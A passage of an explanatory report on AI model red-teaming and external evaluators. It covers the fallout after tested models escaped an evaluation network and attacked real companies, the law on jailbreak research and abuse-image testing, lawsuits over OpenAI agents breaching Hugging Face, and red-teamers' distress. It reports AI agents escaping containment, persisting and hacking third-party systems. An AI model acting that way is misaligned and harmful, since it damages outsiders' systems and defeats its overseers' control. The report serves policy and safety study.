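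Woodward mainly objected to how Irregular counted the incidents. The firm wrote that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic had described three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario. Break-ins with the same cause can still be separate events, particularly for the people whose systems were entered. Woodward also complained that the post had no dates or measurable commitments, so nobody outside could check it.

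The Record was mistaken, at least as the post now reads, to criticize Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the affected third parties. The post states that Irregular "ensured that the affected parties were notified".

Other attacks had less to do with the firm's work. Centers (2026) added in the headline of *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that Irregular "won't share how bad the problem is". Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026) attacked Irregular for being Israeli and for its founders' alleged ties to effective altruism, and suggested that American AI companies should reconsider working with it. A founder's nationality or philanthropy does not affect whether a test network is secure, but when a tester makes the news for a real mistake, people who dislike it for other reasons have an occasion to say so.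 One such article does not show that many people shared the hostility.

Irregular does not appear to have lost its main clients. Anthropic said in July that it looked forward to more joint work, OpenAI said in August that it would continue the partnership, and Adkins still called the firm a partner in September. These statements would not show whether a contract shrank or a potential client went elsewhere.

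It is also unclear whether anyone has sued or investigated Irregular. In early August, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would not tell Martin whether victims were considering legal action, or whether police had contacted them about possible computer-misuse offences. A week later, The Record could not establish whether any authority had opened an investigation.

The firm disabled the affected exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also plans to recheck fictional names before every run, agree on each exercise's set-up with clients in writing, and publish a white paper on running hacking tests safely.

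### The case against the tester and the case against the labs

Irregular controlled the environment. It chose the company name, failed to find the website that used it, and ran exercises with an open connection for several clients over several months. Companies hire such a firm because it is supposed to know how to contain a model that is trying to hack. The labs ran their models with fewer safeguards, but this is normal in a test of maximum ability. It also makes containment more important. An outsider whose records disappeared would reasonably expect the firm that built the network to have checked whether it was connected to the internet.

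The labs trained the models and decided which ones to test and which safeguards to remove. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had the records of its own runs and found three incidents within two days once it looked, so it could have found the January one much sooner. Time pressure may have contributed, since Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which leaves little time to inspect thousands of long runs. If the labs set those deadlines, they share responsibility for what the tester missed.

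Each lab could also choose when to describe Irregular's mistake, while Irregular waited to give its own account until three of them had spoken. Irregular's name came up in connection with all four announcements, though each lab was the subject of only one. A tester with several clients can therefore attract more blame than any of them for a failure they share.

The open connection was mostly Irregular's fault, if Anthropic's "misunderstanding" was only a failure to agree on the set-up. Both sides were at fault for the months of delay in noticing it, and Anthropic was at fault for Mythos 5's persistence. Public guidance now divides the duties in a similar way. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI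 agents. The agencies ask these organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Their definition of an incident includes uninstructed actions that break even an "implicit" limit, so a lab or tester could not excuse a model's attack on a real company by saying that nobody had told the model to stay away.

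## Legal risk and account bans

That guidance is voluntary. A court settling a dispute over a test would first ask who gave permission and whether they had the right to give it. An AI company can let a tester attack its model on the company's computers, but it cannot authorize access to other people's computers or the creation of illegal images. Contracted testers are therefore safer than independent researchers from most claims by the AI company, but not much safer from claims by others.

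### What an invitation covers

Testers whom a company has asked to break its safeguards can cite that invitation in their defence if the company later alleges a breach of its usage policy, unauthorised access to its computers or circumvention of its technical protections. The invitation covers only the agreed work. For example, a red-teamer engaged to look for racist answers would need separate permission to exploit a flaw that exposed other customers' conversations.

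The tester also takes on contractual duties that an independent researcher does not have. The company can sue a tester who reveals confidential information, and some of OpenAI's published clauses are so broad that a tester could break them by answering a journalist's question. A company can also penalize a tester more quickly than by suing. When OpenAI objected to Nathan Labenz's conversations with outsiders in 2022, it ended his part in the project.

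A company's invitation to test its model does not bind outsiders. If the model damages someone else's system during testing, the owner can bring a claim against the tester, the company or both, even if the tester and the company have agreed which of them will pay. The company also cannot guarantee the tester protection from prosecutors.

Independent researchers have no duty of secrecy to the company beyond what its ordinary terms require. But they work without its permission, so the company can enforce its usage policy against them, and they may face claims under computer-crime and copyright law. Laws on illegal images apply to testers with or without permission.

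### Usage policies and account bans

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. The policy is part of the terms of service, so the company can enforce it by closing an account or suing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere as of March 2024. It found that the terms of most leading systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards. Developers also banned generating hate speech, misinformation and abusive imagery, though a researcher may have to try to generate such material to learn whether a model will produce it.

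The companies have an understandable reason for writing flat bans with no exception for research. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to build a bomb sends much the same prompt as someone who wants to build one. A flat ban is easy to apply, whereas an exception would require the company to find out who is asking and why.

The usual penalty is account suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot count the cases or judge whether each suspension was fair. They also reported that enforcement at OpenAI was often lax.

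Reid Southen, a concept artist who works in film, tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material, and got close copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300. According to Longpre and colleagues, he received no warning or justification. Southen is one of their paper's 23 authors, so this account comes from someone with a stake in the argument.

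Customers who deliberately generate copies of films could draw Midjourney into lawsuits. The company warned in its terms at the time that if a customer's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause did not distinguish between someone who copied a film to sell it and someone who did so to show that the model could. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, had a related provision under which people who used its outputs in intellectual property litigation would lose the right to use the model.

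Tim Boucher, the writer who thought the Sora protest was naive, was also suspended after publishing an article about a flaw in an AI system. The order of events suggests retaliation, but a company may suspend someone for the prompts that revealed a flaw rather than for the article about it. If the company gives no reason, the person cannot tell which it was.

Of the seven companies in the 2024 review, only Google and Inflection offered users any justification for enforcement, and the review rated both as partial. OpenAI and Anthropic described how they identified and dealt with violations. The review found some evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but none at the other four companies.

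Many researchers use the same account for all their work, so a ban over one experiment stops the others. Opening a new account may not help, because companies can also block a person's credit card and email address. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying models that run on their own computers, which is one reason so much of this work has used Llama. But the results may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

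### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company that suffers a loss can sue.

How the law applies to jailbreaks is uncertain. A researcher with an ordinary account has permission to send prompts to the model, so the company would have to argue that the researcher exceeded that permission by getting the model to do something the terms forbid. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database. The court held that people do not exceed their access by obtaining information they are entitled to obtain, even for an improper purpose. The ruling helps a researcher who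 only types prompts, but is less help to one who opens a new account after a ban, because the company can argue that it had withdrawn permission altogether.

In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a future administration could withdraw it.

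The wording of the Justice Department's policy also fits some AI research badly. A researcher who gets a model to reveal another customer's data has plainly found a security flaw, but the department might not use that term for a model giving worse medical advice to women, even though this is harmful. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She wants the industry to make the case for AI testers as it once did for ethical hackers.

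Longpre and colleagues argue that the danger of legal action is real, but their examples come mostly from neighbouring fields. Security researchers have faced claims under the CFAA, and social media platforms have sent threatening letters to people who study them. Their closest example from AI is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence. In none of these examples did an AI company sue, or a prosecutor charge, a person who tested a model in good faith. But OpenAI's argument does show that a developer is willing to describe adversarial prompting as hacking when it has a reason to.

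### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The copyright owner can sue. A violation can also be a crime if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an unpaid academic has less reason to worry about prosecution than someone who hopes to profit from finding a flaw.

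An AI company could argue that its safeguards control access to the model and that a jailbreak circumvents them. This is debatable, because safeguards mostly restrict what a model will output to people who already have access. The argument is stronger against someone who defeats a login or extracts the model itself.

Security researchers once asked for an exemption from section 1201 because it hindered their work, and they got one. The Copyright Office considers such requests every three years and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. In 2023 a petitioner asked for a similar exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Office advised against it in October 2024, and the Librarian followed the advice. The Office reasoned that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties because they came from the companies' control over their own platforms, including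 their power to close accounts.

That reasoning is somewhat reassuring for researchers who work only with prompts, since the Office saw account bans as the main obstacle. But it does not bind courts, and people who study bias still lack the express protection that security researchers have. Account bans also remain for the companies to resolve, because no exemption from copyright law can make a company restore an account.

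### Checking for illegal images

A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material faces the greatest legal risk if it does. Creating, possessing or distributing such images is a crime in the UK even if they are entirely AI-made, as the government confirms in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). An invitation from the developer does not protect the tester, because police and prosecutors enforce the law.

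In November 2025, Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested models for this material, for extreme pornography or for intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*). Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. Hanson did not cite a prosecution. Later that month, the House of Lords heard that public safety organisations had the same problem and that their testers could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

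Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the Secretary of State can now make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences involving abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images. The defence can cover testing whether someone has built or adapted a system to make illegal material, or whether an ordinary system could be used to make it. The government's original clause dealt only with child sexual abuse material, but ministers widened it during the bill's passage.

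This power took effect on June 29, 2026, but it protects a tester only after ministers make the regulations and authorise that tester. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. They may also make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government justified the fine by citing how sensitive the test material is and how serious the underlying offences are.

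The arrangement suits developers and established safety organisations, which can apply for authorisation and pay for secure facilities. An independent researcher without authorisation gains nothing from it and may be worse off, because the same act makes it an offence to possess an image generator optimised to make abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The government says the measure is aimed at offenders and will not criminalise AI developers. But a researcher who downloaded one of these models to study it would need to be among those whom ministers permit to hold them.

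US testers have less protection. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from state laws against possessing child sexual abuse material, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that these exemptions do not apply to stricter federal laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies these laws, says in the article that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while the people they imitate are not held back in this way.

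A bill that two US senators introduced in July 2025 would instead encourage developers to find and remove known abuse images from their training data, according to *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), published by Senator John Cornyn's office. Removing those images would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to test the model's outputs. A model trained on both images of children and pornography may be able to combine the two and produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none.

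### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises to independent researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The first promise is a legal safe harbor, under which the company would agree not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would cover the search for any output that the usage policy forbids, whether hate speech or leaked data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether the promise applied.

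In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect the privacy of anyone whose data they came across, report flaws to the company and give it time to act before publishing. Stricter rules could apply to the most dangerous methods. If a dispute reached court, the researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions.

The second promise is a technical safe harbor, under which the company would not suspend researchers for this work. The paper suggests two ways to provide it. In the first, universities, nonprofits or a public body would vet researchers, issue them credentials for the company's models, and answer for any misuse under those credentials. The University of Michigan has played a comparable role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. In the second, the company would keep control of access but explain each suspension and allow an appeal, ideally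 to independent reviewers.

A researcher with only one of the two promises could still suddenly lose an account or receive a legal demand after publishing, depending on which promise is missing. Neither promise covers criminal liability, which only governments can remove, so the proposal also calls for government guidance and, where appropriate, legislation on tests that produce illegal content. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a later policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), points out that Congress already encourages companies to protect security research but that AI safety research has no equivalent.

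Longpre and colleagues argue that protecting researchers would not make malicious use easier, because protection would depend on what people did and not on what they called themselves. Someone trying to obtain instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and a company that had promised not to interfere might hesitate to close the account. Under their proposal, though, a person who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would fail any later review, so the company could still sue or ban them.

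This is a good answer for the legal half, because lawsuits always come after the event, but it is less convincing for the technical half. A company suspends an account partly to prevent the next harmful answer, and a review a month later cannot retrieve a weapon design that someone has already copied. Vetting researchers in advance deals with this better, but it brings back some of the gatekeeping that the authors want to end. They acknowledge that a company could choose very few partners or leave out its critics. An appeals process carries less risk of misuse because the company can still suspend first. Southen would also have learned the reason for each ban and been able to contest it.

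### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. They judged the safe harbors at Anthropic, Meta and Cohere to be partial as well. Those at Anthropic and Meta covered conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not jailbreaks or harmful outputs. They found no safe harbor at Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

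In January 2026, the intermediary HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of terms that any organisation can adopt for tests of its AI systems. CyberScoop reports that adopters promise, among other things, not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The second promise offers researchers some help against outsiders whom the adopter cannot control, but support could mean anything from a letter confirming that the work was authorised to payment of the researcher's lawyers.

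Standard terms spare researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company. They can also limit a company's sole discretion to judge good faith. Under HackerOne's older safe harbor for general security research, the two sides should look to common best practice when they disagree about good faith, and researchers should ask before doing anything borderline. The safe harbor excludes extortion (HackerOne, *Safe Harbor*).

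Companies that adopt the AI terms can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but it is unclear which leading AI developers have done so. Adoption may be slow, judging by the older terms, known as the general safe harbor. In May 2026, 171 of the 590 HackerOne programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%) had adopted them, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). The count covers companies of every kind and comes from a small security project, so it indicates little about AI developers.

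Anthropic's 2026 programme for cyber jailbreaks appears to give researchers a lawful way to report one type of finding. But agreeing to receive jailbreaks is different from promising not to suspend the people who find them, and a researcher would want that promise in writing before starting.

There is even less evidence that companies have adopted the technical half, which would protect researchers from account bans. None of the seven companies in the 2024 review both published its enforcement process and gave users reasons and an appeal, and OpenAI's expansion concerned legal protection. As of late 2026, independent researchers therefore need to read each developer's current terms, because a promise not to sue may not protect their accounts.

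### Who is liable for what a tested model does

An AI company's safe harbor does not bind the owner of a system that the company's model breaks into. Two lawsuits over OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face may begin to clarify who, if anyone, is liable to such an owner. OpenAI was running its own test and no external tester is a defendant, but the plaintiffs' arguments could also apply to external testers.

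Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued first, on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off the agents' hacking safeguards and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended. It wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

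LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An evaluation firm uses the models it tests and may modify them, so it would probably lose this defence too. The plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case, including that the firm's conduct led to the harm.

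California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it is therefore a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 of them public. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its unfair competition law (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened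 its safeguards.

LASST's theory is more worrying for external testers than Bonta's. Bonta's case depends partly on what OpenAI told the public, and an evaluator usually makes fewer public promises than a company with a mass-market product. But evaluators often switch off safeguards too, and UK AISI's faulty prompt gave models an apparently unsolvable task. If a court accepts that such choices amount to causing a break-in, a contractor that made them could also be liable. Any tester who now leaves a connection open would also find it harder to plead ignorance, because the July 2026 incidents were widely reported.

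Federal law is no clearer. In August, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could face liability under the CFAA when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, thinks that what OpenAI's models did would probably fall under the CFAA if a person had done it, but that the absence of a human operator complicates the case. The firm also sees a gap in British law, where the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious hacking. Such an offence could cover testers as well as developers, depending on what counted as a release.

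*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Responsibility may also be divided when a lab supplies the model and an outside firm builds the test, as Irregular did. According to ImmuniWeb's *Irregular won't reveal if more AI labs were hit*, it is unsettled whether the evaluator, the lab or both would owe the main legal obligation to the organisations whose systems the models entered. An evaluator that signs a contract before a court decides this has to allow for a victim suing it over another company's model.

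## Isolation and distress under confidentiality

Testers can suffer from the work itself, even if they avoid lawsuits and public quarrels. Red-teamers have to invent cruel or dangerous requests and read the answers. Many do so on short contracts without health benefits, and an NDA may discourage them from discussing the work with a friend, a colleague or a therapist. These problems need different remedies, because counselling does not fix irregular pay and the material would still be disturbing in a permanent job.

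### Acting as the attacker

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a red-teamer takes on a persona, such as a racist or a sex trafficker, invents a plan that this person might use, and judges how harmful the model's answer is. Sometimes the red-teamer first has to study real extremists. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there use language.

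Red-teamers read material similar to what content moderators review for social media companies, but they get a model to produce it rather than reviewing what other people wrote. Success often means getting something worse. This can cause moral injury, the guilt and shame people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

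Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, described their red-teaming in *The Boston Globe* in January 2024. They wrote that the work takes "a deep emotional toll" and that they expected to remember a "dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair" for far too long (quoted in Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025, *When Testing AI Tests Us*). WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, interviewed the pair the next month and reported that some red-teamers were calling for more support.

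Mindrift recruits people for this work, but in its own *Red teaming* (2025), a quality checker on an AI safety project recalls that contributors "really struggled" with playing malicious users.

### Lessons from actors, therapists and war photographers

Pendse and colleagues argue that employers should treat distress as a workplace hazard, like dangerous chemicals in a laboratory. They divided red-teaming into four activities, matched each with an occupation that makes similar demands, and searched the literature on that occupation for ways of coping, but collected no new data.

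| What the red-teamer does | Comparable occupation | Remedies to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a malicious user | Actors | Step out of the role after each session; discuss with others how it felt |
| Imagines the harm that could follow | Therapists and social workers | Vary the assignments; see each test as part of a shared effort |
| Records the harmful output | War photographers | Learn one's own signs of stress and cut exposure when they appear |
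| Repeats the process | Content moderators | Shrink images and mute sound; talk to trained peers |

Actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to have the patients' symptoms in their own lives. Theatre companies therefore use "de-roling", a routine that helps performers separate themselves from a character. Red-teamers could do the same by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person, or by using a different username and chat application for testing. War photographers have similar rituals for starting and ending a session with disturbing pictures, such as imagining that they are putting on a raincoat.

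Pendse and colleagues also propose changes that only an organisation can make. It could employ someone who knows the work well enough to notice unusual signs of distress, keep counsellors separate from management, and tell red-teamers which safeguards their findings led to.

Typing cruel requests to a chatbot is plausibly stressful, even though a red-teamer knows the victim is imaginary, while a war photographer sees real people die. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The experiment does not show that the stress lasts.

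The paper reports no tests of these remedies on red-teamers. The research on moderators also gives reason for caution about the most common remedy, mental health services. Moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, and so did those with access to mental health services, but using the services made no significant difference. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to seek help, which would hide any benefit.

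### What studies of red-teamers have found

For direct evidence about red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on the *Globe* article and on Zhang and colleagues. Gillespie and colleagues use the same two sources, and their essay also presents no new data. The three academic papers share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research. They are therefore not independent evidence that red-teaming causes distress.

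Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Most were content moderators or labeled data for training AI. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and just four of the nine respondents did it exclusively.

Participants reported moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant alertness to danger. On average, though, the people surveyed rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and said that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among those who spent longer with the material without a break. The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on it, in stretches of an hour and a half, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours. One participant called the job "scarring [their] brain for money". Pendse and colleagues repeat the phrase when they discuss red-teamers, but they don't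 identify the participant as a red-teamer where they quote the survey response.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) assessed 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea before and after a red-teaming session. Many people there consider such graduates inferior, and each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. One had ChatGPT play a job interviewer who belittles a candidate with a regional accent.

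Participants' distress rose on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 1.08), which counts as a large effect. They also became more conscious of stigma and less confident in how others valued their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and in interviews participants described a stronger sense of agency from protecting others.

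The study had no comparison group, so participants' distress may have come from reading insults about themselves rather than from prompting the insults. Kim and colleagues took the second measurement immediately after the task, and no participant later reported lasting distress to them. They also excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, whom a company might have hired.

Companies often recruit people who have experienced prejudice because these people notice bias that others miss. The results raise concerns about this practice, since the recruits also have to read abuse aimed at themselves. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative.

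Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, including some at outside testing firms. More than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues studied how organisations run this work. They found that organisations marginalised their more vulnerable red-teamers, but did not measure distress.

Anthropic asked the several hundred crowdworkers it hired to attack an early chatbot about their wellbeing, and they reported feeling positive about the task, according to Pendse and colleagues. Although this result comes from the company that set the task, it is evidence that distress is not inevitable.

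Nobody has established what share of red-teamers suffer distress, or how often it lasts. A reliable estimate would need a representative sample, but no list exists of the volunteers, freelancers and vendors' staff who do the work. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. That figure can't be assumed to hold for red-teamers, who may spend far fewer hours with the material but take a more active part in creating it.

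### Outsourcing and insecure work

Gillespie and colleagues describe red-teaming as labour that companies increasingly move from their own employees to outside vendors, often overseas. Employees usually have secure jobs, though they may not really be free to refuse a red-teaming assignment. When a company divides the work among contractors in several countries, outsiders find it harder to trace who does it, and the workers find it harder to claim legal protection.

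Insecure work can also make distress worse by cutting workers off from help. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues cite a content moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

Scale AI, a company that hires people to produce and check training data, has faced several lawsuits. In one, filed on January 17, 2025, contract workers accuse it and two other firms of failing to warn them how disturbing the material would be, as Morgante (2025) reports in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*. The workers allege depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, according to the National Law Review.

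Other suits are about pay. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes a former worker's claim that Scale AI wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors. He says the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce payments. Gazetteer SF describes another case, in which a former employee alleges that pay for a task stopped when its allotted time ran out. If so, a worker who paused to recover from a disturbing answer might have lost money. Gazetteer SF also reports that the US Labor Department dropped its investigation of the company.

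These are allegations, and the workers trained models in various ways, with red-teaming at most part of the work. The lawsuits still show why counselling alone would not be enough. The workers who sued over disturbing material wanted a warning before they accepted the job, and the others wanted lawful employment and full pay.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers form a professional body like SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, to negotiate paid recovery time and health insurance across employers. But SAG-AFTRA members qualify for insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. A tester who takes on one or two short projects a year could miss both thresholds.

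Automation may not solve the problem either. Pendse and colleagues expect that if software takes over routine attacks, people will be left with stranger and more disturbing ones. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies might then spend less on the wellbeing of the few remaining workers.

### Who a tester can talk to

An NDA can stop testers from talking about a bad day at work. OpenAI's published Supplier clause, for example, has no exception for a conversation with a therapist. A company is unlikely to sue over such a conversation, and therapists have their own duty of confidentiality. Still, a tester without a lawyer may not want to risk it, particularly since OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from its GPT-4 red team after he described the model to friends.

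Pendse and colleagues point out that an NDA may not cover a tester's feelings, so red-teamers from different companies could meet to discuss them. Selinger and Leong's description of the dead face names no model or client, which suggests that testers can sometimes describe their distress without breaching confidentiality. But it is often hard to separate the distress from the finding that caused it. If a tester cannot sleep because a model explained how to poison a relative, giving the reason reveals a gap in the model's safeguards.

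None of the studies compares red-teamers under NDAs with red-teamers who are free to talk, so the separate effect of secrecy is unknown. People can become distressed without secrecy. Kim and colleagues' participants became upset within 45 minutes of using public chatbots, before any silence could have affected them. Secrecy is more likely to slow recovery than to cause the initial distress. This fits the finding that moderators who talk to colleagues are less distressed, and the account of one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees, who was relieved to learn in group therapy that others felt the same.

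People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to contracts. Another of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees compared seeking comfort from family to exposing them to "second-hand smoke". Some content moderators avoided counsellors for fear of traumatising them, or because they thought the counsellor might report back to their employer. Gillespie and colleagues therefore question whether the lack of demand for on-call therapists at a 2023 hacking event with more than 2,000 volunteers showed that the event was safe, as its organisers claimed.

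Removing the NDA would not overcome this reluctance, and few companies would agree to remove it before a launch. A narrow exception to the NDA would let testers speak to a therapist and to others on the same project. This would help most for red-teamers who work alone, because an evaluation firm's staff can usually talk to the colleagues who ran the test with them. Letting testers on the same project talk to each other would reveal little, since they have all used the model already.

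## Who agrees to test and who declines

People whom a company invites to test a model can weigh these costs before they sign anything. A simple participation model assumes that they accept if what they gain is worth more than what they expect to lose:

pay + access + influence + credit > lost publication + backlash + legal loss

Each loss on the right is its probability multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of a backlash that would cost someone $30,000 in work counts as $3,000. Pay means what the person earns from testing minus what they could have earned elsewhere in the same hours.

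Real decisions are less neat than this formula. A colleague's respect can't be converted into money, some people refuse certain contracts on principle, and the formula leaves out distress. But it helps show which contract terms matter to which testers.

### Three invented testers

The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars. They describe a salaried evaluator at a testing firm, an early-career academic who must publish to get a permanent job, and a freelance artist who gets most commissions through other artists.

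| | Evaluator | Academic | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Access | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Influence | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Credit | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total gain** | **22** | **16** | **12** |
| Lost publication | 50% × 8 = 4 | 80% × 20 = 16 | 20% × 5 = 1 |
| Backlash | 10% × 30 = 3 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 40% × 30 = 12 |
| Legal loss | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 150 = 3 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| **Total expected loss** | **9** | **20** | **14** |
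| **Balance** | **+13** | **−4** | **−2** |

Only the evaluator accepts these terms. If the company changes them one at a time, a right to publish removes the publication loss, and an indemnity removes the legal loss. Anonymity removes the backlash but also the credit.

| Balance after the change | Evaluator | Academic | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | +17 | **+12** | −1 |
| Indemnity | +15 | −1 | −1 |
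| Anonymity | +13 | −5 | **+6** |

The academic agrees to test when offered the right to publish, while the artist agrees when offered anonymity. Anonymity makes the offer slightly worse for the academic, who had little backlash to fear and would be unable to list the work on a CV. The artist would decline again if the chance of being identified and attacked rose above 20%.

The indemnity changes nobody's decision because a lawsuit is unlikely in all three cases. It would matter more for a hacking test with a live internet connection. If the connection raised the evaluator's chance of a legal loss from 2% to 20%, the balance would fall from +13 to −5, and an indemnity would raise it to +15.

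Money is a poor substitute for the missing terms. Doubling everyone's pay would leave the academic $1,000 short and the artist exactly undecided.

Real testers often have to guess at these numbers. The Sora artists joined a programme they later objected to, and many FrontierMath contributors learned of OpenAI's role only after doing the work. Labenz, who tested GPT-4 unpaid, must have valued access or influence highly.

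### Objections to the GPT-5.5 bounty

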